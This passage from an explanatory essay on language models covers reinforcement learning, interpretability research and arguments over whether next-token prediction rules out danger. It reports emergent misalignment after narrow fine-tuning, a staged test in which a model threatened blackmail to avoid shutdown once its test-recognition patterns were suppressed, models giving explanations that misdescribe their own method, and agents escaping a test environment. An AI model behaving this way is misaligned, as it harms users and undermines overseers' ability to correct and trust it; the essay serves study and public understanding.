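3. The program subtracts the average. Right answers are now 0.75 above it and wrong ones 0.25 below. (DeepSeek also divides by the standard deviation, 0.43 in this case, which gives 1.73 and −0.58.)
4. The computer changes the parameters to make every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

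The model learns from its own answers, and a check on each answer determines what training strengthens. Apart from some limits on how far the model may move in one step, the push on each token is the one from pretraining multiplied by the answer's score. Suppose the model gave a token a probability of 40 per cent. In pretraining, the token's logit would get an upward push of 0.60. If a right answer scores 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25, the push becomes 0.75 × 0.60, or 0.45 upwards, in a right answer and 0.25 × 0.60, or 0.15 downwards, in a wrong one.

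This is a crude way to give credit. Every token in a right answer gets the same score, including those in a pointless detour or a slip that didn't affect the result. And when all 16 answers are wrong, their scores all equal the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, all 16 answers will be wrong 85 per cent of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as a central weakness, because the model gets no signal from the problems just beyond its ability. The paper proposes a curriculum, which normally means working up from easier problems.

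The results can still be large. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and several answers to each question, for a total of over five million answers. Its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human competitor. Its answers also grew longer and contained more checking and changes of approach, though DeepSeek had given it no worked examples of either.

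R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its working. Few pretraining texts mix them this way, but the reward depended only on the result and a basic format, so the model lost no reward for doing it. When DeepSeek trained the successor, R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language. People found the working easier to read, but performance fell slightly.

### In what sense a chat model still predicts

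After all these stages, a chat model still produces a probability for every token and a program still picks one, but the probability means something different. In a base model, it estimates how often similar text continues with that token. Reinforcement learning has no existing text to match, so the probability now shows how likely the model is to write the token after training has strengthened whatever scored well.

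Suppose 70 per cent of the web pages that answer a question repeat a popular mistake and 30 per cent give the correct answer. Pretraining pulls the model towards giving each answer in those proportions. If a later stage of training rewards the correct answer, the model moves towards giving it every time. The answers a model is likely to write can therefore be very different from those that are common on the web.

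Piper concludes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not simply next-token predictors. A reader objected under her article that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage. The reader argued that fine-tuning and hidden prompts only shift the distribution of predictions, and that almost all the information comes from pretraining. The reader is right that the output still takes the form of next-token predictions, but Piper is right that training no longer rewards only prediction. Her further argument, that a chat model can write deliberately unpredictable text when asked, is weaker, because odd words are a likely continuation of a request for odd words.

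A 2024 article in The New Atlantis said that preference training usually changes the parameters only a little, but predicted that the gap between chat models and the statistics of the internet would grow. Experiments can test whether later training stages add anything of substance, and researchers have disagreed about the results since 2025.

### How much reinforcement learning adds

The main evidence for the reader's side comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so this measure picks up abilities that a single attempt would usually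 miss.

The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version with 128 attempts each. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made good solutions more frequent but added no new ones, and even removed some. They found that a model could gain new ways of reasoning from distillation, which means learning from a stronger model's answers.

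A model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning, and this is more likely to happen at least once when it gets many attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if the working is also correct, and reports that trained models do better than base models at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and made a good but small check. They read the successful working for 25 of the hardest problems that the base model had solved in one test, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

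Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that much of the gain from training came from very few tokens. They ran a base model with 4 billion parameters alongside its trained version on 120 competition problems. They used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and the base model's token everywhere else, which was about 96 per cent of the text.

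| Who chooses the tokens | Solved with one attempt | Solved with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, with about 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's habitual first word, recovered about a third of the gain, which is hard to call a new mathematical skill. The other replacements mattered more, and the base model couldn't supply them itself. When it used its own first choice at the same kind of position, it solved only 14.7 per cent of the problems. So most of what the mixed system wrote came from pretraining, but reinforcement learning had supplied good decisions at the points where a solution could succeed or fail.

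Two other groups argue that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities by improving or combining old ones. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models only on single steps in made-up systems of algebra, then tested them on problems with up to five steps. They explain that a model that gets each step right 30 per cent of the time gets five in a row right only 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70 per cent, it gets all five right 17 per cent of the time. The model can therefore solve some long problems that had looked impossible, without having trained on any long problems.

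In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model rules for transforming strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that combined two rules. The model learned to handle combinations it had never seen, including longer ones. Next-token training on the same data didn't produce this ability. According to the group's own summary, practising single rules wasn't enough either, which fits poorly with the algebra results. In experiments reported in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to combine steps only if earlier training had included some combined problems.

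Part of the disagreement is about what counts as being able to do something. A model with a 0.24 per cent chance of success per attempt will probably fail 128 times in a row, but it has a 91 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. Whether it already had the ability before training depends on how many attempts are allowed. A person who asks a chatbot a question usually gets one answer, so a rise from 0.24 to 17 per cent matters whether or not it counts as a new ability. "It only shifts the distribution" is probably a fair description of much of this training, but it leaves out the size of the shift.

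Yue's and Zhang's groups also experimented on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods then in use, and think that training on a larger scale, or with many rounds of action and feedback, might go further.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change answers that have nothing to do with the training examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with responses containing security holes that nobody had asked for. Afterwards the model also gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear when they trained the model on secure code, or when the requests were for insecure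 code to use in teaching.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. They tested the models on 44 questions and counted only answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice.

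Rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning had the same effect. This is harder to explain as imitation, because the models received only a score for each answer and had no malicious text to copy. In their written reasoning, some of these models took on characters such as a "bad boy".

The leading explanation is that a model learns during pretraining how villains and swindlers talk, as well as how doctors and teachers do, because it has to predict all kinds of text. Fine-tuning on harmful answers then seems to make it more likely to talk like a villain on any subject, because it uses the same parameters for every subject. The teaching example fits this explanation, since an honest teacher has a reason to write insecure code. The OpenAI group found a pattern in the model's internal numbers, which they labelled a "toxic persona". Adding this pattern to a normal model made its answers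 malicious, and subtracting it from a misaligned model suppressed such answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of similar patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

The effect is real, but its size is hard to measure. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) found that it varied between questions, and that a model's internal state before the narrow training partly predicted which answers would go wrong. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points to evidence that the measured amount can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't distinguish malice from a general loss of ability.

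The fix is also uncertain. The OpenAI group removed the misalignment with 200 harmless examples, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery that depended largely on the length of the responses. When the lengths were similar, further training could make the models misaligned again.

Most of these experiments fine-tuned models on many deliberately wrong answers written by a model, with little other data. When the OpenAI group used ordinary human writing, it saw broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own records is therefore unlikely to make it broadly misaligned by accident, but if that happens, a test that covers only the subject of those records could miss it.

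## What the model computes between question and answer

Training rewards a model for the text it produces, regardless of how the model arrives at it. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas could answer "Austin" because it has stored that answer, because similar wording often comes before "Austin", or because it first works out that the state is Texas. The reply looks the same in all three cases, so researchers in a field called interpretability try to tell these cases apart by examining the numbers inside the model while it runs.

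### Reading internal activity and changing it

A single number in a token's vector rarely has a clear meaning, because the model represents more concepts than the vector has numbers and spreads each concept over many numbers. Researchers therefore look for patterns across the whole vector.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small formula that researchers fit to predict a fact from the vector. Even an accurate probe can give the wrong idea of how the model stores that fact. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight-line formula to predict how many characters the current line of text contained. It accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variation, but the model stored the count in quite a different form.

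In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They trained a substitute for its feed-forward layers, made up of 30 million "features", few of which are active at once. They labelled features by reading the texts that activate them, then diagrammed which features activate which others on the way to an answer. Because the substitute copies the model imperfectly, the diagram is only a hypothesis about how the model reaches that answer.

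A third tool, the Jacobian lens, comes from Gurnee and others at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the vector would affect the tokens the model writes now or later, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. The result turns any vector into a ranked list of words:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

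Here h is the vector, J is the table of average effects for that layer, norm rescales the result, and W is the table the model uses to turn its last vector into logits. The words at the top of the list are those the vector generally makes the model more likely to write at some point, even if it doesn't write them this time.

Readings from the three tools don't show whether the model uses a pattern. To test that, researchers change the pattern inside the original model and let the model finish its calculation. If they suppress the "Texas" pattern and the answer stays the same, the pattern may have been a by-product. If they replace it with "California" and the answer becomes "Sacramento", the model was using the pattern.

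### Facts looked up and facts combined

A language model's way of answering simple factual questions can fairly be described as "looking it up". Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of outside responses that Anthropic invited. When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", attention combines "Michael" with "Jordan", and the feed-forward layers then add facts about him stored in the parameters, including basketball and Chicago. This happens at the word "Jordan", before the model has processed the words about sport. Attention later retrieves "basketball" from that position. The model therefore retrieves facts about a person rather than a stored answer to a particular question.

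Answering the Dallas question requires knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it named things that weren't capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features produced "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the answer came partly from recall and partly from combining the two facts.

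Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so one success may not be typical. The 2026 study tested two-step questions more systematically. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swapping the hidden step produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

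The spider pattern might contain a trace of "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly, without a second step. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the animal took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, which suggests that the model computes the animal before the number of legs. Nanda finds this persuasive, and he reproduced the study's core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public parameters. On some of his prompts, however, the two swaps worked about equally well, so the order may be less clear in other models.

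### Sums

Arithmetic with several steps shows the same kind of order. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the lens, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 in a later layer, and then 49 in the final layers.

But a model can get each step right without using the method taught in school. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by doing two calculations at once. One estimates that the sum is in the low nineties. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95.

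In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that the open models they examined did arithmetic using many separate units, each with a simple rule of thumb, rather than a general procedure. A unit might respond, for example, when the result falls within a certain range. No single rule gives the answer, but enough of them together usually favour the right number. The rules also apply to sums the model has never seen, so it isn't just memorising sums. A correct procedure for carrying digits would work on numbers of any length, but a model that relies on these rules can do well on ordinary sums and fail on unusual ones, where the rules don't combine to single out one number.

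### Rhymes chosen in advance

Claude 3.5 Haiku writes one token at a time, but it can compute candidate rhymes for a line before starting it. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers could change the last word by suppressing these features at the line break and adding one for "green", but the same change at other positions had no effect.

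The 2026 study showed that the planned word also influences the words before it. After "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 planned "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When researchers replaced the planned word "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed planned words in the other poems, or the model may sometimes write without planning. Each plan covered only one line of verse, so these plans are not evidence that a model pursues aims over hours or days.

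Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* how training a model only to predict the next token can teach it to prepare a rhyme eight words early. Later positions use attention to read from earlier ones, so training on an error in predicting the eighth word also adjusts what the model computes at the first. When the researchers blocked this route in small models, the models couldn't learn a task that required them to record, early on, which tokens came after the letter A and use this later.

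### Counting characters in a line

Many old emails and court rulings have lines of a fixed width. To predict where such a line breaks, a model has to know how many characters the line already contains, but it receives tokens rather than characters. In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, the lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add nine characters including the space before it, so the line has to break.

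When Claude 3.5 Haiku continued text wrapped at a fixed width, between 15 and 150 characters, it usually put the line breaks in the right place by the third line. To decide where to break a line, which people judge by eye, the model adds up the lengths of the tokens, compares the total with the width of earlier lines, and checks whether the likely next word still fits.

The model stores the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a twisting curve that takes up about six dimensions of the vector. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander roughly explains this as a compromise between using a separate dimension for each possible count, which would take a hundred or more, and using a single dimension, which would pack the counts too closely to tell them apart. A second curve holds the line width, and attention heads rotate one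 curve against the other so that they match when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a good estimate of how many remain.

Two tests support this reading. Removing the dimensions that hold the count made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the stored count with that of a longer or shorter line changed whether the model broke the line. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeats the task on public models, reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it places line breaks.

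### Models of a board and of the planets

A model that predicts well might contain a representation of whatever produced its data, which researchers call a world model. The best-known early evidence comes from the board game Othello. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. Probes could still read the contents of each square from the model's vectors. When the researchers changed the model's record of a square, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

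Rofin and colleagues report, however, that in later tests Keyon Vafa and colleagues found the board model fragile, especially for different boards that allow the same next moves. A model that only has to predict a legal move gets no immediate benefit from telling such boards apart.

Rofin and colleagues then trained an Othello model and measured what had pushed it to represent each square. Learning to predict the next move clearly pushed the model to represent squares that affected which moves were legal next. For the other squares, this push was indistinguishable from zero. The model still learned to represent them to some extent, because they mattered for later moves and because it uses the same parameters at every position. As a result, it represented some squares better than others. Next-token training can therefore produce a world model, but that world model is most reliable for the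 details that the predictions depended on.

Vafa and colleagues later tested whether a transformer would learn a law of nature, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained it on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet. This should have been easy if the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, but the forces it gave didn't follow that law. The formula that best fitted them also changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

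Kepler described planetary orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, so people have also made good predictions without knowing the underlying law. But the result is strong evidence against assuming that a model that predicts well must have understood the cause. The orbit model was small and specialised, and a test on planets can't show what a chat model has learned about medicine or chess. Each subject needs its own test, preferably one that uses the supposed knowledge for a task other than the one the model was trained on.

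### Which answers depend on hidden steps

The words that the lens picks out account for at most a tenth of the variation in a model's activity in any layer. The 2026 study compares them to a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience for a small store of information that many parts of the brain can use. In one test, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the model's activity. They made the same swap for every question, and the model gave the capital, language and continent of China. In 192 broader trials with countries, animals, months and number words, swaps succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

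An experiment with a Spanish passage shows which tasks depend on the workspace. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence the researchers had inserted. Grammar and style evidently depend on other activity that the swap doesn't affect.

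The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens patterns at each position across a band of layers. They kept the patterns for words the model was about to write, so that the removal wouldn't simply block its output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those from an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The model did almost as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and finding a quoted answer in a passage.

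Performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its working. Written steps can evidently replace some that the model would otherwise have to hold internally, which fits the large gain DeepSeek measured from a chain of thought.

All three descriptions of how a model answers are right some of the time. Models look up simple facts, continue familiar kinds of text with well-practised routines, and combine intermediate results when a question requires it, sometimes while also using a shortcut. Readers can't tell from an answer's wording which of these produced it. In the argument from mechanism, "it only predicts the next word" therefore describes a model's output, but not how much computation went into choosing the word.

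This division between routine and flexible work is less well supported than the results of the individual swaps. The lens can only name concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and some readings make no sense to the researchers. It finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, perhaps because it doesn't work there. Nanda believes that models have some working memory of this kind, but he isn't convinced by every detail of the account. Anthropic also did most of this research on its own models, whose parameters outsiders can't examine, so his replication on Qwen is more valuable than another result from Claude would be.

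### When a model explains itself

After Claude 3.5 Haiku had added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had done so. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1, but the tracing had shown it using a different method. The model had learned how people explain addition from human texts, and had separately learned a way to add by being trained to get sums right. Nothing in training required its explanation to match its method. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that people also invent explanations for their own mental processes.

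Written working can mislead in a more worrying way. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a mathematics example in which Claude started from the number the calculation was supposed to reach and found steps that led there. The result looks like a derivation, so a user who checks only whether the steps sound reasonable could easily accept it.

However, models sometimes describe their own activity correctly. In the 2026 study, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model said rugby, so its report depended on the internal pattern.

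Whether a model can report information depends on whether that information has reached the workspace. When Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing a text with fixed line widths, the lens showed no character counts, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When someone asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So a model can accurately report a number it has just retrieved but still wrongly describe the routine that normally uses that number.

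Companies would like to read a model's internal activity directly instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model never resorted to blackmail, but before it had written anything, the paper's lens for reading internal activity showed the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

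Nanda thinks the effect is probably real but harder to interpret than it looks. Suppressing "fictional" also makes the model less likely to write that word, and what it writes early in an answer changes what comes after. He expects the lens to help suggest explanations of odd behaviour, with many false alarms and some misses. The researchers don't claim it would catch every harmful plan, because a behaviour that training had made routine might never pass through the workspace.

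### What this means for consciousness

The word "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness, and the findings have revived the question of whether language models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, hold that being conscious of something simply means the information has entered the workspace, so in their view a machine could in principle be conscious. They still advise caution about Claude, which has no body and no lasting memory of its past.

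Researchers at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness in AI, and a colleague at Rethink Priorities think the results should make people slightly more open to the idea. They remain highly uncertain because the theory came from comparing conscious and unconscious processes in humans, so it may leave out conditions that every human meets and a computer doesn't, such as being made of living cells.

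What a model says about its feelings doesn't settle whether it has any. When the 2026 researchers suppressed workspace patterns while Claude described its own experience, its language became flat and mechanical. The same happened when it described a person waiting by the phone for bad news, so the patterns evidently help it write about anyone's experience, not just its own. Anthropic doubts that any experiment could prove whether Claude feels anything.

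## Whether predicting the next word rules out serious danger

Most people who dismiss the danger of language models argue that the model only guesses the next word, without relying on any theory of consciousness. TechTalks' *Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?* (2023) gives one of the clearest versions of this argument: "Guessing the next word is just not sufficient to take over the world." The article responds to the public statement that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and argues that even much larger models would still be statistical word predictors.

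Spelled out, the argument from mechanism runs like this:

1. A language model only predicts the next word.
2. A system that only predicts the next word cannot understand, plan or want anything.
3. Only a system that can understand, plan or want could seriously threaten society.
4. So language models do not seriously threaten society.

If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows. The TechTalks writer concluded only that language models pose no "direct existential threat", and even mentioned two lawyers who faced court sanctions because ChatGPT had invented six cases in their brief. People who repeat the argument tend to drop the restriction to extinction, so their version must also rule out fraud, hacking and bad advice.

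### Whether the system only predicts

A chat model's output takes the form of predictions, even though later training rewards good answers rather than likely ones. Kelsey Piper complains in The Argument that people use this fact to suggest something false. She calls this "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims about climate change that are rarely false as worded but leave educated readers misinformed. She was criticizing Tyler Austin Harper, who had written in The Atlantic in 2025 that language models don't think but make statistically informed guesses about the next word.

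Piper also argues from what the products can do. While writing her article, she asked Claude for a base model that would run on her laptop, and within five minutes it had installed GPT-2. In another window it was modifying a computer game for her. When the game crashed, it found her screenshot of the error message, worked out the cause and fixed it. Claude also added a feature to a project for one of her readers, but the subtle bugs took so long to track down that the reader broke even on time at best. Neither anecdote measures how good the model is, but in both the system changed files on a computer, which a reader wouldn't expect from the phrase "it predicts the next word".

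The economics writer Noah Smith relied on the first premise in his Noahpinion post *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023). "All they do is talk," he wrote, "and they only do it when you tell them to." He argued that language models can't deal with a bank or change their internet address "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do". Smith was largely right about the chatbots of early 2023, but his reassurance depended on what companies had built by then. Companies have since built and trained models that still predict tokens but can also operate computers, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

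Some critics of the industry have changed their language. One, who writes the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, has stepped back from calling agents "stochastic parrots". This critic already had another term, "stochastic flocks", and saw an Anthropic executive's diagram of how Claude Code's agents work as vindicating it.

### Shannon's guessing game

The second premise is persuasive largely because guessing the next word seems like an easy, mechanical task. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, measured how predictable English is. He had people guess the letters and spaces of a hidden passage in order, guessing until they got each one right, and recorded how many guesses each took. In one passage of 102 characters, the person guessing got 79 right on the first try.

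Completely random text made from 26 letters and a space carries about 4.75 bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Shannon estimated from the players' guesses that English carries only 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character for someone who has seen the previous hundred characters. The next character is then about as uncertain as a choice between two characters instead of 27. The players guessed this well by using whatever they knew, from spelling and grammar to stock phrases and the subject of the passage.

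Simple statistics do much worse. Three years earlier, Shannon had produced imitation English by opening a book at random, reading until he found the last word he had written, and copying the word that followed it. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026), lecture notes for mathematicians, reprints the result, which begins "The head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Counting longer sequences doesn't solve the problem, because most of them have never occurred. Williamson searched Google for "tickled an echidna" and found no page containing the phrase. A system that predicts new sentences well therefore can't just look up how often each sequence has occurred.

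As predictions improve, the remaining mistakes become harder to remove. Williamson illustrates this by hiding one symbol in the middle of a proof from Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. A mathematician can tell from the paragraph that the symbol must name a point, but not which point. A reader who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which point it is. Williamson concludes that a system which predicts very well "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

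The example shows that some tokens are very hard to predict without following the argument, but not that any particular model follows it. A model may have memorised a famous textbook, and the model that predicted planetary orbits did so without learning Newton's law. Because the training loss is an average over all tokens, a model can also achieve a low loss by predicting commas and common phrases well, even if it fails on the few symbols that require geometry.

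### Text that is harder to predict than to write

The TechTalks writer also claimed that language models could never exceed human intelligence, because everything they "know" comes from fallible people. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* answers with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In it, doctors write case histories of a new disease that none of them understands. When a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, the doctor only has to write this down. Predicting the fever before reading about it requires some knowledge of the disease. With enough case histories, a very good predictor might work out a theory of the disease that none of the doctors had.

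*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives a more exact example, texts that begin "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". The writer can pick the primes first and multiply them, as in 11 × 13 = 143. A model predicting the text is given 143 first and has to find 11 and 13. If the primes have hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to do this. So predicting text can require abilities that the people who wrote it lack. But it can also require more than any model can do, since a model of a given size will fail once the numbers get large enough.

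Cao and Vempala's main theorem concerns checkers, programs that read k tokens at a time and try to tell a model's text from real text, perhaps by looking for bad grammar or wrong sums. They prove that any successful checker can be used to improve the model, by making the continuations it flags less likely. If the checker flags the model's text more often than real text by a margin of ε, this correction lowers the average loss per token by at least ε²/4k. So if next-token training has found the lowest loss possible for a model of one size, and a slightly larger model can't lower that loss by ε²/4k, no checker below a certain size can flag the model's text more often than real text by ε.

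For a margin of 10 percentage points and passages of 100 tokens, ε²/4k is 0.01/400, or 0.000025. By comparison, giving the true token a probability of 50 per cent produces a loss of 0.69. A tiny difference in next-token loss can therefore mean a noticeable difference in whole passages, which helps explain how training on one token at a time can produce coherent paragraphs.

The theorem describes something very different from a commercial chatbot. It covers recurrent neural networks, an older design that processes text in order and keeps a working memory, and it assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, which nobody can guarantee in practice. Its limit on the model's computing time is also absurdly high. With the same margin and passage length, the limit has more than 300,000 digits, even if the unspecified constant in the formula is only 1. The guarantee is an average over beginnings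 taken from real documents, so it doesn't cover a user's strange prompt. It also concerns only how well the output matches the training text, so a model would reproduce popular mistakes in that text as well as correct derivations.

Even so, the theorem refutes one common reason for accepting the second premise, the belief that a system trained to predict one token can learn only local patterns.

### Simpler descriptions and what they leave open

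The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that the second premise doesn't follow from the first, because a simpler description of what a system does doesn't show what it can't do. Deep Blue could accurately be described as a computer that only crunched numbers, but it beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The inference would work only if someone showed that a next-token predictor can't do the task in question. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, similarly argues that next-token prediction alone gives no clear answer to straightforward questions about models. A model predicts tokens both when it gets a sum right and when it gets one wrong, so describing it as a next-token predictor doesn't explain the difference.

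Millière and Buckner nevertheless think the sceptical view is a good place to start. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, whose programmers had stored a suitable reply to anything a person might say. It would talk like a person, but hardly any philosopher would call it intelligent, because it only looks up its replies. Millière and Buckner treat "language models are Blockheads" as a null hypothesis, an assumption that researchers keep until the evidence refutes it. Psychologists who study animals do the same when they first try to explain clever behaviour as a reflex. Millière and Buckner conclude that models sometimes repeat their training text but can also blend its patterns into something new.

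The TechTalks writer's best point is that a correct solution doesn't prove the model reasoned its way to it. Experiments that change a hidden step inside the model can settle whether it did, though the output alone can't. The writer then assumed what needed to be proved by saying that "we know" predicting the next word is not reasoning.

Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that people confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system now does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but people doing arithmetic aren't thinking about reproduction. He also draws on predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. He thinks people are predictors in the same sense as language models, and that both do arithmetic using internal machinery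 they are unaware of.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist prominent in AI safety, has said that people who are speaking "are just next-word predictors too". Philip Ball rejected this in Prospect, implying that linguists and cognitive scientists hold no such view. He also quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor's warning that such comparisons encourage people to see themselves as faulty machines. Emily Bender similarly told WHYY that people do reuse phrases they have heard, but they do so because the phrases mean something to them and they want to communicate.

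Ball and Bender's argument is stronger than Russell's, since a person usually has something to say before choosing the words. Alexander is more careful than Russell, because he compares ways of learning rather than ways of speaking and calls the analogy close but not exact. His main point doesn't depend on the comparison with brains. Training selects for results, and a system can reach the same result in many ways, so researchers have to examine a model to find out which one it uses.

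### The octopus and the bear

The best argument for the second premise comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). The paper defines meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it, which always concerns something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so a system trained only on text has no way to learn what speakers intend to convey with them.

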